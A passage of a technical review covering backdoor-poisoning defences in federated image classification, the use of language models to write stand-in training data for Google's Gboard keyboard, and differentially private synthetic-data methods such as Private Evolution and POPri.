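TrojanDam had the lowest backdoor accuracy in 11 of 14 combinations of attack and trigger on CIFAR-10. Its worst result was 35.97 percent, after 100 rounds of an attack that also optimised the trigger, compared with 82.68 percent for the next best defence. When four in ten participating clients were malicious, backdoor accuracy with TrojanDam was 15.62 percent under one attack and 29.58 percent under a more closely coordinated one. FoolsGold, a defence that looks for suspiciously similar updates, did better against both, at 13.10 and 10.38 percent.

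Protection costs some accuracy on the main task, and the cost grows with the flood data. Dai and colleagues recorded the round in which backdoor accuracy first reached 35 percent:

| Flood images | Round in which backdoor accuracy reached 35% | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 588 | 89.0% |
| 400 | 1,874 | 87.6% |
| 600 | 1,990 | 87.0% |
| 800 | 2,104 | 86.7% |

Main-task accuracy without an attack was 90.2 percent, so 800 flood images lowered it by about 3.5 points. The attacker eventually got through in every row, so TrojanDam only delays a persistent attacker. More flood images lengthen the delay. If the attack started in round 430, as in the main tests, 200 images held it off for only 158 rounds and 800 images for 1,674. Training more kernels recovers some accuracy but shortens the delay. With 400 flood images, raising the share of key kernels from 15 to 25 percent raised main-task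 accuracy from 87.2 to 89.1 percent, but the attacker got through in round 1,369 instead of round 1,910.

Attackers who know how TrojanDam works can try to evade it. In one test, the attacker used its own unrelated images to estimate which kernels the server would choose, then avoided those kernels. Backdoor accuracy was 19.7 percent after 500 rounds, and 14.3 percent when the server trained a quarter of the parameters. This is reassuring only if the attacker's estimate was close to the server's choice, and Dai and colleagues do not report how much the two overlapped. In another test, the attacker sent very large updates. Backdoor accuracy was 69.3 percent with clipping alone, 52.5 percent with TrojanDam alone, and 18.9 percent with both. Much of the protection against this attacker therefore depends on clipping.

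### Does it matter which images the server uses?

With CIFAR-10 as the task, Dai and colleagues varied the source of the flood images and the source of the shadow images separately. The attack they used reached 78.91 percent backdoor accuracy when clipping was the only defense.

| Source of flood images | Shadow images from CIFAR-100 | Shadow images from a set of 300,000 random images |
|---|---|---|
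| CIFAR-100 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| 300,000 random images | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Random noise | 55.7% | 63.3% |
| EMNIST | 65.0% | 72.1% |

Backdoor accuracy depends far more on the flood source than on the shadow source. Replacing CIFAR-100 with EMNIST as the flood source raised it by more than 40 points, while changing the shadow source never moved it by more than eight. Dai and colleagues attribute the increase to EMNIST's limited visual variety, since each image is little more than a light shape on a dark background.

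Both shadow sources in the comparison consist of varied photographs, so the table doesn't show whether a badly matched shadow dataset would work. Dai and colleagues left out EMNIST and noise as shadow sources because those images vary too little for the server to give them distinguishable labels.

The two shadow sources may also be unusually close to the task. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both labelled selections from one collection of tiny web photographs, and Dai and colleagues cite a single 2009 report for both. The 300,000 random images probably come from the same collection. If so, the three sets share image size, blur and the usual framing of web photographs, and differ mainly in their subjects. Even the subjects can be similar, since CIFAR-100 includes wolves, buses and pickup trucks, and CIFAR-10 includes dogs, cars and trucks.

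Hein and colleagues provide indirect evidence that this closeness matters. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about noise. Its average confidence fell from 0.825 to 0.100 on noise and from 0.800 to 0.327 on house numbers, but only from 0.764 to 0.761 on CIFAR-100. The network's confidence on CIFAR-100 therefore probably comes more from a real resemblance between the two sets of photographs than from the general overconfidence of ReLU networks. A server whose clients hold chest X-rays could not count on finding unrelated images that resemble them as closely.

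The best evidence that unrelated images can work comes from the tests with EMNIST as the main task. The flood and shadow images in these tests were CIFAR-10 photographs, so the model had to label planes and frogs as handwritten characters. TrojanDam cut the backdoor accuracy of three attacks to between 10 and 19 percent, compared with 100 percent under clipping alone, while main-task accuracy stayed at 99.5 percent or higher. Backdoor accuracy was also low, between 12 and 13 percent, when the clients' class proportions differed strongly.

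A defence can evidently work when none of the server's images resemble the clients' data. But the flood images also came from CIFAR-10, so the shadow images may not be why it worked. EMNIST is also an easy task, and a network that gets more than 99 percent of it right probably has a lot of spare capacity.

### Do the shadow images do anything?

Shadow labels contain nothing about the task beyond what the global model has already learned. In round 400, the CIFAR-10 model misclassified more than a fifth of the main-task images. If it confuses cats with dogs, the images it labels "cat" will include many that look more like dogs, and training on them reinforces the confusion. The server can't detect this because it has no correct labels to check against. Relabelling every round helps only to the extent that the clients' training has improved the model since the last labelling.

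A model that already has a backdoor is a worse case. Any shadow image with a feature similar to the trigger would get the attacker's label, and the server would strengthen the backdoor by training on it. Dai and colleagues started the defence 30 rounds before the attack, so their experiments don't cover this case.

The equal class sizes are also an assumption. They suit CIFAR-10, where the clients' combined data has the same number of images in every class. Real clients' data is rarely so even, and the server usually doesn't know the true proportions. If 95 percent of the clients' images showed healthy tissue, a balanced shadow dataset would give far too much weight to the rare diseases.

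The TrojanDam paper doesn't report a run without shadow data in its main text or appendix. Two more experiments would test the claim. A run with flood images alone would show whether the shadow images help at all, and a run with real CIFAR-10 images instead of shadow images would show how much worse the shadow images work. The single-computer test shows that unrelated images with random labels fail on their own and that adding real data fixes this, but not that adding more unrelated images, labelled by the model, would also fix it.

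The method itself gives some reason to expect a small effect. If the server averages the loss over all images, as is usual, the gradient on the combined data is a weighted average of the flood gradient g_f and the shadow gradient g_s. The difference that ranks the kernels is then

(800 g_f + 300 g_s) / 1,100 − g_s = 0.73 × (g_f − g_s)

The shadow gradient is probably much smaller than the flood gradient, because the model already predicts the shadow labels. The standard classification loss pushes up the score of an image's labelled class in proportion to one minus the model's confidence in that class. For a shadow image with a confidence of 0.76, the push is 0.24. For a flood image with a random label out of ten, it is 0.9 on average. The flood images would then largely determine which kernels the server selects, which fits the finding that the shadow source hardly matters.

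Shadow images could still help in the training step. They train the model to repeat its current predictions, much as in distillation, which may limit the damage that random labels do to the main task. The comparison of sources gives only backdoor accuracy, so it would not show this benefit.

### Unrelated images as a test for attackers

BackdoorIndicator also uses unrelated images, but it needs no substitute for main-task data. Li and Dai had noticed that a second backdoor with the same target class helps preserve the first. Their explanation is that images with a trigger are themselves out-of-distribution, so the second backdoor reinforces the link between unfamiliar inputs and that class.

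The server plants a harmless imitation of a backdoor in the global model by training it on 800 unrelated images with random labels. It then restores the batch-norm statistics and sends the model to the clients. Honest training should erase what the model learned about these images, but a malicious client's backdoor should preserve it for the attacker's target class. The server checks each returned model's accuracy on the planted images, class by class, and rejects the update if accuracy on any class exceeds a threshold (95 percent for CIFAR-10).

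In one CIFAR-10 test, the method caught 99.2 percent of malicious updates and wrongly rejected 15.0 percent of honest ones. It does worse early in training. When the same attack began in round 400 instead of round 1,200, the method caught 95.2 percent and wrongly rejected 25.7 percent. The malicious updates it misses accumulate, and in a long attack that Dai and colleagues ran, backdoor accuracy rose to 40 percent before detection became reliable. They therefore wanted a defence that doesn't depend on catching attackers.

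The false alarm rate depends on where the planted images come from. Li and Dai found that the method wrongly rejected 19.0 percent of honest updates with the 300,000 random images, 22.4 percent with CIFAR-100, 32.3 percent with EMNIST and 41.3 percent with noise. It still caught at least 90 percent of malicious updates with each source.

*Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) traces the false alarms to *OOD prediction bias*, the tendency of a network to put unfamiliar images into a few classes with high confidence. Suppose a client has mostly pictures of ships and its model labels nearly every unfamiliar image a ship. The model gets nearly all the planted images whose random label happens to be "ship" right, so it exceeds the threshold even though the client is honest. Clients with unusual data are probably the most likely to trigger these false alarms, and their data may be the hardest for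 the server to replace.

Li and colleagues propose a method, also called Coward, that reverses the test. It relies instead on the observation that a new backdoor with a *different* target class tends to overwrite an older one. The server plants a pattern that makes the model classify unrelated images as one chosen class. Honest clients mostly preserve the link between pattern and class, but an attacker's own backdoor destroys it. The server rejects a model if it assigns fewer than 5 percent of the images with the pattern to the chosen class. Prediction bias now rarely gets an honest client rejected, because the pattern usually outweighs the bias.

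The table compares how often the two methods wrongly rejected honest updates. Both caught at least 95 percent of malicious updates in every row.

| Main task | Planted images | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | EMNIST | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 57.4% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 44.6% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | EMNIST | 34.0% | 5.3% |
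| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 60.0% | 4.4% |
| EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | 57.8% | 2.2% |
| EMNIST | CIFAR-100 | 58.7% | 1.5% |
| EMNIST | Noise | 73.5% | 4.8% |

BackdoorIndicator generally does worse as the planted images become less like the task's images, although EMNIST was a better source than CIFAR-10 when the task was CIFAR-100. Coward is much less sensitive to the source. An attacker can try to preserve the server's pattern by guessing its class. Guessing again each round cut the detection rate from 100 to 62.5 percent, but backdoor accuracy in the global model reached only 22.9 percent because preserving the pattern weakened the attacker's own backdoor.

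Prediction bias may also explain why Dai and colleagues could not make shadow data from EMNIST or noise. If the global model puts nearly all such images into one or two classes, the server has none left for the others. Coward avoids this problem by not using the model to label images. It assigns each class of unrelated images to a main-task class by a fixed rule, so every handwritten 3 might be labeled a cat. Li and colleagues argue that what these labels mean doesn't matter as long as they stay the same from round to round. They also found that BackdoorIndicator's random labels made the prediction bias stronger and less stable than with no planted images. TrojanDam gives its flood images new random labels every round, so it may have the same side effect, but Li and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

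## Can a language model write the stand-in data from a description?

A company that has never seen its users' messages can still describe them as short, informal texts that go mostly to friends and family and contain a lot of typing mistakes. A large language model can turn that description into as much text as the company wants. Google has done this for its Gboard keyboard since 2024 and has tested the results on real users' phones.

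### Prompts for phone messages

Gboard's next-word models used to start training on C4, a public collection of more than 360 million passages from web pages. Wu and colleagues replaced C4 with text that PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, selected or wrote. They couldn't look at anyone's typing, so they based their prompts to the model on common sense about how people use phones.

One prompt was used to filter C4 by having the model classify whether people were likely to discuss each passage's topic on their phones. The filter kept a passage about a barbecue class for beginners, for example, and removed a railway timetable. It kept about 17 percent of the collection.

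Another set of prompts produced conversations from scratch. Each prompt gave a person's age and gender, a chat app, a time of day and a kind of day, such as a Monday in autumn. The model listed people this person might message, then topics for each recipient, and then wrote a conversation on each topic. Wu and colleagues added the lists for variety. The five details in the prompts allow at most about 74,000 combinations, so the 30 million conversations average at least 400 per combination.

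Even so, the conversations used only 79.3 percent of the 30,000 words in the keyboard's vocabulary, compared with 99.6 percent for C4. The sampling settings probably reduced the variety of words. The model picked each next piece of text from the 40 most likely candidates, at a *temperature* of 0.2. A temperature T raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/T before the draw, so at 0.2 a candidate that is half as likely as another is drawn 1/32 as often.

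Wu and colleagues therefore also had the model convert a fifth of the filtered web passages into phone conversations. Although there were only 10 million of these conversations, they covered 99.0 percent of the vocabulary because the web passages supplied the rarer words.

### What the new text was worth

To compare the datasets, Wu and colleagues trained the same small network on each and measured how often it correctly predicted the next word in users' own typing. Each measurement used more than 100,000 phones. None of the models in the table had yet been trained on users' data.

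| Pre-training data | Size | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 782 GB | 11.82% | 4.41% |
| Filtered C4 | 136 GB | 14.25% | 4.91% |
| Generated and converted chat | 29 GB | 13.08% | 4.01% |
| Filtered C4 and chat | 166 GB | 14.52% | 5.25% |

The combined dataset beat C4 by 2.7 percentage points in the United States and 0.8 in India, which are relative gains of 22.8 and 19.0 percent. Filtering alone accounts for about 90 percent of the American gain and 60 percent of the Indian one, so most of the benefit came from choosing among texts that people had written. In India, the chat data on its own did worse than unfiltered C4. None of the prompts mentioned a country, and Wu and colleagues suggest adding one.

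Both pre-trained models then went through the same federated training with differential privacy. In the United States, the model pre-trained on the new data reached 17 percent accuracy after about 600 rounds, compared with 1,100 for the C4 model. In India, the two models were about equally accurate during this stage. In live tests of the final models, American users had to change 0.64 percent fewer words and typed 0.11 percent faster. The improvements for Indian users were 0.05 and 0.04 percent, respectively.

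The synthetic data therefore mostly saved training time. Private training still raised accuracy for American users from 14.5 percent to at least 17 percent, so users' typing contained much that the prompts had missed.

Wu and colleagues also filtered the dataset with a privately trained keyboard model. They kept a text if this model gave it at least as high a probability as the model without private training did, and if it met minimum standards for probability and known words. The filter uses information from users, but it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because anything computed from a differentially private model keeps the same guarantee. Filtering cut the dataset from 166 to 32 gigabytes and raised accuracy in the United States from 14.52 to 15.09 percent, but it didn't help in India.

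The filter kept 52 percent of the chat data but only 12 percent of the web text. A typical machine-written message therefore seems closer to real typing than a typical web sentence, though the machine-written messages are less varied as a collection.

### Writing the mistakes

Gboard also has a proofreading feature, whose language model is trained on pairs of faulty and corrected sentences. The older production data came from web pages in which software had detected grammatical errors. In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead added errors to clean text.

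Zhang and colleagues began with the phone-like text from the earlier project, sorted it into 20,000 clusters by meaning, and took ten documents from each. They then told Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, to imagine being an English teacher and add the grammatical errors that students would be likely to make. The model also had to explain the errors and correct them. If the corrected sentence differed from the original, they discarded the pair, which removed about 40 percent. Finally, they used a set of rules to add typos such as swapped or missing letters, which left them with 1.2 million pairs.

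The prompt includes grammatical knowledge but no information about how often phone users make each error. Verb errors make up 52 percent of the grammatical errors in the data, and more than 80 percent of the examples contain two or three errors. Zhang and colleagues checked that every standard type of error occurred, but had no real messages to compare the proportions with.

### Reweighting by live results

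Google did have results from earlier A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions of a feature. Scores on the old test data had not matched these results well. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for weights on the test sentences that would make the offline scores better predictors of live results:

1. Two small language models score each correct sentence y by the average log-probability of its words. One, S_p, has trained only on C4. The other, S_f, has also trained on users' typing, with federated learning and a privacy guarantee of ε below 10.
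2. A formula turns the two scores into a weight between 0.01 and 2. It has three adjustable numbers, a, b and c, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

   w(y) = 0.01 + 1.99 × σ(a S_f(y) + b S_p(y) + c)

3. For each proofreading model that Google had already tested live, the engineers check which sentences it corrects acceptably. Its offline score A is the average of w(y) × χ, where χ is 1 for an acceptable correction and 0 otherwise. A larger language model does the judging.
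4. A straight line, α₁A + α₀, predicts each live measure, such as the rate at which users accept corrections.
5. An optimiser adjusts a, b, c and the lines to minimise the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty if the average weight moves away from 1.

The fitted values were a = 40.64, b = −30.44 and c = −1.59, so a sentence gets more weight if training on users' typing made it more probable. The large values make the formula almost a yes-or-no rule. For example, three sentences with an S_p of −5 and S_f values of −3.6, −3.7 and −3.8 get weights of 1.97, 1.12 and 0.05.

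The fit uses A/B results for only ten models. If there were two live measures, the optimiser had to set seven numbers from twenty results. The ten models were probably similar, as versions of the same product, so their results carry less information than those of ten unrelated models would. Overfitting is a serious risk with so little data. The weighting formula has only three numbers, which limits this risk because the optimiser can't pick out individual sentences that happen to improve the fit.

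Zhang and colleagues tested for overfitting by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its results. They repeated this on five more models, keeping the weights but fitting new lines because the live measures had a different scale. The table gives squared errors in units of 10⁻⁵, with the standard deviation across models. The middle column gives the errors for a yes-or-no rule based on the earlier project's filter.

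| Models predicted | Equal weights | Yes-or-no rule | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten used for fitting, total error | 15.1 | 14.1 | 11.9 |
| Each of the ten when left out | 5.3 ± 2.8 | 4.2 ± 2.4 | 4.0 ± 3.2 |
| Each of five further models | 0.35 ± 0.42 | 5.4 ± 7.1 | 0.21 ± 0.26 |

The fitted weights have the lowest average error in every row, but their advantage over equal weights is smaller than the standard deviations on the left-out models, so it could be due to chance. Their average error per model also rises from 1.2 on the models used for fitting to 4.0 on those left out. The error with equal weights rises similarly, so even a straight line is hard to fit reliably to so few models.

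Zhang and colleagues selected the synthetic pairs with a weight of at least 1, about half of them. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a model small enough for phones, first on all the synthetic pairs and then on a mixture of the older data and the selected pairs. In a live test, key measures such as the acceptance rate were 2.47 to 7.18 percent better than with a model trained on the older data alone.

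That test doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the two models also differed in their data and training schedule. The offline tests suggest a modest effect. On the older test data, the share of acceptable corrections was 68.7 percent with the older training data, 69.2 percent with the new schedule and unselected pairs, and 70.5 percent with selected pairs. A simple mixture without selection or the new schedule reached 70.2 percent. A model trained only on synthetic pairs scored 66.6 percent on the older test data and 87.5 percent on synthetic test data, so the choice of test set could reverse the ranking of two models.

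### What Google deployed

By July 2025, Google was using both methods in its products. According to Xu and Zhang, synthetic text improved the pre-training of Gboard's small models, and the reweighted pairs helped fine-tune its proofreading model. The work also contributed to a proofreading tool that Google offers to app developers. Xu and Zhang quote the 22.8 percent gain for the United States but not the lower figure for India.

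Google's engineers describe private training on users' data as "still critical" for launching the small models. They call small, privately trained models "buttress modules" when these help a larger model produce more representative data. They had thus concluded that public data and their own knowledge of phone typing were not enough.

Engineers can read synthetic data before they use it, and they can train any model on it, including models too large for phones to train. By September 2026, Gboard's newer system for training on encrypted user data had handled models of up to 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues name generating synthetic data inside the protected hardware as a further use. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* notes that synthetic data "may not accurately represent real-world use", which is a reason to run tests inside that hardware too.

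### How narrow is prompted text?

More recent models write better than PaLM 2-S, but their text is still less varied than real text in most comparisons. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro for 100,000 short conversations and compared them with exchanges from the internet forum 4chan. They measured the overlap in two-word sequences between random pairs of texts. It averaged 0.012 for the prompted conversations and 0.0037 for the real ones, so the prompted ones repeated one another about three times as much. However, 4chan is an unusual forum, and more elaborate prompts might have produced more varied conversations.

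In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave the models much more help. They extracted users' goals from 5,000 real conversations with an AI assistant about coding and 5,000 about writing. For each goal, 24 models then played the user. Mehri and colleagues grouped the conversations by user behaviour and compared how common each group was among real and simulated users, on a scale where 0 means identical proportions.

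Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best simulator, differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing, compared with 0.028 and 0.020 between two sets of real users. It rarely reproduced terse messages and blunt instructions, and it added greetings and thanks that real users seldom write. Larger models were not consistently better. A server's description would usually contain less than these goals did, so data written from it would probably differ even more from real users' data.

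Studies of simulated customers found the same excess of politeness. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 29.0 percent of people's messages were short, but only 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's were. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2 percent of simulated users' messages and 19.9 percent of real ones. The simulations in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) also lacked shoppers' angry or urgent messages. People write differently to friends than to a shop or an AI assistant, so these figures don't apply directly to a keyboard. But friends often send each other short and irritable messages too, and a keyboard has to handle them.

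However, *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that a random sample of real chatbot users was not always more diverse than recent synthetic datasets, although a carefully selected subset of 5,000 real users was. Careful prompting can therefore produce a lot of variety, but a varied dataset can still contain the wrong things in the wrong proportions.

### Slang, dialects and proportions

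New words are hard to get from a description, because its author and the language model may not know them yet. Google Research's *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* gives "Wordle" and "COVID-19" as examples of words once missing from the keyboard's vocabulary, along with spellings such as "cooool". Google looks for such words on users' phones with privacy-preserving counts.

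*How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compares a dictionary of human slang with slang generated by GPT-4o and Llama 3. The human slang was often about sex, money and swearing, while GPT-4o's was about things like energy, excitement and laughter. Wu and Sun suggest this may be because models are trained to avoid offensive output. When existing words took on new meanings, the distance between the old and new meanings also varied about half as much in GPT-4o's slang as in people's. A slang dictionary probably overrepresents sexual slang, but a keyboard model pre-trained on GPT-4o's slang would still learn little of it.

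Models have a similar problem with minority dialects. De Timmerman (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, had models continue 100 excerpts from real conversations. Every model used fewer features of the dialect than the human speakers did, even with several turns of it in the prompt. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models used too little of the dialect's grammar, and that they wrote stereotyped content in an unusually positive tone. Naming a dialect in a prompt may therefore produce a caricature of its speakers.

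The proportions can be wrong even when every kind of message is present. Of the 40 kinds of day in Wu and colleagues' prompts, 11 are holidays. If each kind was equally common, more than a quarter of the conversations were set on a holiday. Zhang and colleagues took ten documents from every cluster, which helps coverage but gives rare topics more weight than they had before.

Leaving the proportions to the model doesn't solve this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models could state a distribution fairly well but did not reproduce it when they answered one request at a time, and that changing the temperature or the prompt did not fix this. In *Privasis* (2026), a large collection of invented personal records, East Asian and Latin American people were among the groups underrepresented relative to real populations.

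### Ways to widen the data

The best-supported remedy is to start from real text, which raised vocabulary coverage from 79.3 to 99.0 percent in the Gboard work. When Jiang and colleagues had a model rewrite the 4chan exchanges to remove offensive content, the overlap between texts hardly changed, at 0.0038. A federated server can start only from public text, so the result cannot be broader than its public sources.

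Prompts can also counteract repetition. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) attributes much of the repetition to the lack of memory between batches, which leads a model back to the same likely ideas. It proposes keeping a record of earlier output and changing the prompts as generation proceeds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another technique, which is to ask the model for several responses with a probability for each and then draw one at random. This relies on the model being better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it.

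Combining models helps if they differ enough. Drawing each simulated user from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 reduced the gap that Mehri and colleagues measured on coding from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing two models that behaved alike gave a larger gap than using the better one alone. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that training on text from several models made the trained model's output more varied than training on text from one model did.

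*DialectLLM* (2026) presents a method for generating conversations in nine national varieties of English, including Indian and Nigerian English. The conversations are meant for training assistants, so the method separates features that speakers use from those that suit an assistant's written replies. A keyboard dataset would need the speakers' features, including fillers such as "like".

All these methods can add missing material, but the server can't learn from them how often its own users type it. That information has to come from the clients, which can provide it without sending their text, for example through private votes on synthetic samples.

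## Can clients shape the stand-in data without sending their own?

Several methods let clients tell the server something about their data without sending it. In the most common design, the server proposes examples and the clients report which ones resemble their own. In other designs, clients send statistical summaries or artificial examples, or the server learns from models that clients have trained. All these signals depend on private data, so they can reveal some of it unless a formal guarantee limits what they disclose.

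### Voting on candidates

*Private Evolution* works like selective breeding. Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023) proposed it for images in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*. It needs a generative model that can do two things: produce new samples, and produce variations on a given sample. With federated clients, a round goes like this:

1. The server generates a set of candidates. In the first round it has only public knowledge to go on, such as the prompts that Wu and colleagues wrote for Gboard.
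2. It sends clients each candidate's *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar texts or images close together.
3. Each client computes the embeddings of its own records and casts a vote for the candidate nearest to each one. Clients with many records scale their votes down to a fixed limit.
4. The server receives the total for each candidate, with random noise added.
5. It keeps the candidates that did well and asks the model for variations on them, which become the next candidates.

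If each record has one vote, the noisy count for candidate j is

H̃ⱼ = (number of private records nearest to cⱼ) + N(0, σ²)

where N(0, σ²) is random noise with standard deviation σ. Adding or removing a record changes a single count by one, so a modest amount of noise can hide it. The votes are all or nothing, however. As *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) points out, replacing a record either moves a whole vote or changes nothing, so the noise can't shrink when the old and new records are nearly identical.

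Lin and colleagues tested the method on images held in one place. On CIFAR-10, with a generator trained on public ImageNet photographs, it matched the image quality of the best earlier method at ε = 0.67, compared with ε = 32 for the earlier method. It did worse when the private images looked very different from the public ones. For microscope images of breast cancer tissue, a classifier trained on the synthetic images was 79.6 percent accurate at ε = 7.58. Privately fine-tuning a generator on the real images had given 91.1 percent at ε = 10.

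The method works much better than theory predicts. With embeddings of 128 numbers, halving the error could take 2¹²⁸ times as many records in the worst case. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (McMillan, Talwar and Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation. A text generator's variations differ in only about 15 effective directions, so there are far fewer possibilities to vote on. This explanation holds only if the variations can move towards the private data. If they can't, the process can get stuck with candidates that are the best available but still wrong.

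Later work has extended the method. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (2026) applies it to tables of records, and *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025) replaces the generative model with a simulator. PrE-Text (2024) adapts the method to federated text. The server puts the winning texts into prompts as examples, generates a large dataset from them, and trains a small model on it for phones to use. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on PrE-Text, describe this process in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*.

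### Why rare content disappears

Suppose 1,000 people each vote for one of four candidate messages. The noise added to each count has a standard deviation of 30. The formula McMillan and colleagues use then gives an ε of about 0.7 over ten rounds, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The server subtracts a threshold of 60 from each noisy count and sets negative results to zero. The table shows one possible draw of the noise.

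| Candidate | Votes | Noise | Noisy count | After the threshold | Share of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner plans | 480 | +12 | 492 | 432 | 54% |
| Work schedules | 310 | −25 | 285 | 225 | 28% |
| Football results | 190 | +18 | 208 | 148 | 18% |
| A rare illness | 20 | +9 | 29 | 0 | 0% |

The message about the illness survives only if its noise is more than +40, which has a probability of about 9 percent. If it doesn't survive, the next candidates are all variations on the other three messages, and the generator may never produce another message about the illness.

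Without the threshold, the rare message would often survive, but so would many useless candidates. A real set has thousands of candidates, and many get no votes. Among 1,000 of those, about half would have positive counts by chance, adding about 12,000 false votes to the 1,000 real ones. The threshold cuts the false votes to about 250.

More voters would help, because the noise stays the same size. With 100,000 people in the same proportions, the illness would get 2,000 votes and easily survive, provided those votes all went to the same candidate. If the server had 100 messages about illnesses, each might get only 20 votes again.

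McMillan and colleagues show that splitting votes in this way can eliminate a large minority even without noise. In their example, 70 percent of the data belong to one group and 30 percent to a very different one. The server keeps three candidates, two from the majority and one from the minority, and makes two variations on each. With 1,000 records, the four majority variations get 175 votes each and the two minority variations get 150 each, so the top three all come from the majority.

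Drawing the survivors at random in proportion to their votes doesn't solve the problem. With three draws, the chance of picking only majority candidates is 0.7³, or 34 percent, and the chance of picking only minority candidates is 3 percent. The chance that both groups survive is therefore 63 percent for one round and about 10 percent for five. Real systems keep thousands of candidates, so they would rarely lose a 30 percent group this way, but they are as likely to lose a much smaller group as this example is to lose its minority.

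Their remedy, GAPE, uses the candidates' positions in the embedding space to choose survivors so that few votes lie far from the nearest one. A second candidate from a well-covered group therefore adds little. They prove that if the first set of candidates already has one near each group, GAPE finds every well-separated group above a minimum size, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of records. In tests on medical abstracts and Reddit conversations, GAPE was about as good overall as keeping the top candidates, and it covered more of the real data's variety when ε was large.

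### Turning scores into preferences

Private Evolution leaves the generator itself unchanged and discards the losing candidates. In April 2025, Hou and colleagues proposed POPri, which uses both winners and losers to fine-tune the generator:

1. The server builds 1,800 prompts, each with three example texts from a public source. For each prompt, Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, writes ten new texts.
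2. Each client scores all 18,000 texts. A text's score is its average *cosine similarity* to the client's records, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for those at right angles.
3. The client shortens its list of scores to a maximum length of 1 and adds noise. Secure aggregation gives the server only the total.
4. For each prompt, the server pairs the text with the highest score with the one ranked fifth.
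5. It fine-tunes the model to prefer the first text in each pair, then starts again with the new model.

The fifth-ranked text worked better than the lowest. A text that is nothing like the clients' data teaches the model little, while the noise could easily swap the top two. For the fine-tuning, the server uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log s(τ × [log(Ψ(y₊|x) / Ψ₀(y₊|x)) − log(Ψ(y₋|x) / Ψ₀(y₋|x))])

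Here x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred text and y₋ the rejected one. Ψ and Ψ₀ are the probabilities the current and original models assign to a text, s maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ controls how far the model can move from the original. The loss falls when the preferred text gains more probability than the rejected one.

Hou and colleagues tested POPri on 57,000 abstracts from the biology archive bioRxiv, 134,000 speeches from the US, British and Canadian legislatures, and a set of medical abstracts. They used only texts published after Llama's training data ended, so the generator could not have memorised them. In the first two datasets, each abstract or speech counted as one client. The table shows how often DistilGPT2, a small language model, correctly predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) at ε = 1.

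| Training | bioRxiv | Speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 60.6% | 68.4% |
| Federated learning with DP, better of two methods | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Private Evolution | 66.3% | 70.4% |
| POPri | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Private data without protection | 72.2% | 74.5% |

The POPri paper summarises its bioRxiv result as closing 68 percent of the gap between private and non-private accuracy, compared with 52 percent for earlier synthetic-data methods and 10 percent for federated learning with DP. The percentages calculated from the accuracies in its table are 69, 49 and 10. On the speeches, POPri closed only 48 percent of the gap.

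Federated learning probably did so badly because it has to add noise to 82 million parameters, while POPri adds noise to 18,000 scores. With the same noise on each number, the total noise is about 67 times as large for the parameters. Sending scores is also much cheaper for clients:

| Cost per round | Federated averaging | Private Evolution | POPri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers each client downloads | 82 million | 700,000 | 7 million |
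| Numbers each client uploads | 82 million | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| Computing time on the client (GPU seconds) | 4.8 | 0.0027 | 0.01 |
| Computing time on the server (GPU seconds) | Negligible | 326 | 13,548 |

Raising ε from 1 to 7 made almost no difference to either synthetic-data method, so noise does not explain why they do worse than training on the real text. Some of the loss must come from the generator or from how little information the scores contain.

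Average similarity is a coarse signal. If all embeddings have length 1, a text's average similarity to a client's records depends only on the average of those records' embeddings. Suppose 70 percent of the records point in one direction and 30 percent in another, at right angles to it. A text typical of the majority scores 0.70 and one typical of the minority scores 0.30, but a text halfway between them scores 0.71, even though none of the records point in that direction. Comparing only texts from the same prompt limits this effect, because some prompts may produce only minority texts.

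Votes would keep the two groups apart, but Hou and colleagues found that votes worked much worse for POPri. Often none of a prompt's ten texts got a vote, which left the server with random pairs. They also found that POPri's texts grew more like the real ones for several rounds and then bunched together again. They attribute this to overfitting, and the averaging may contribute to it.

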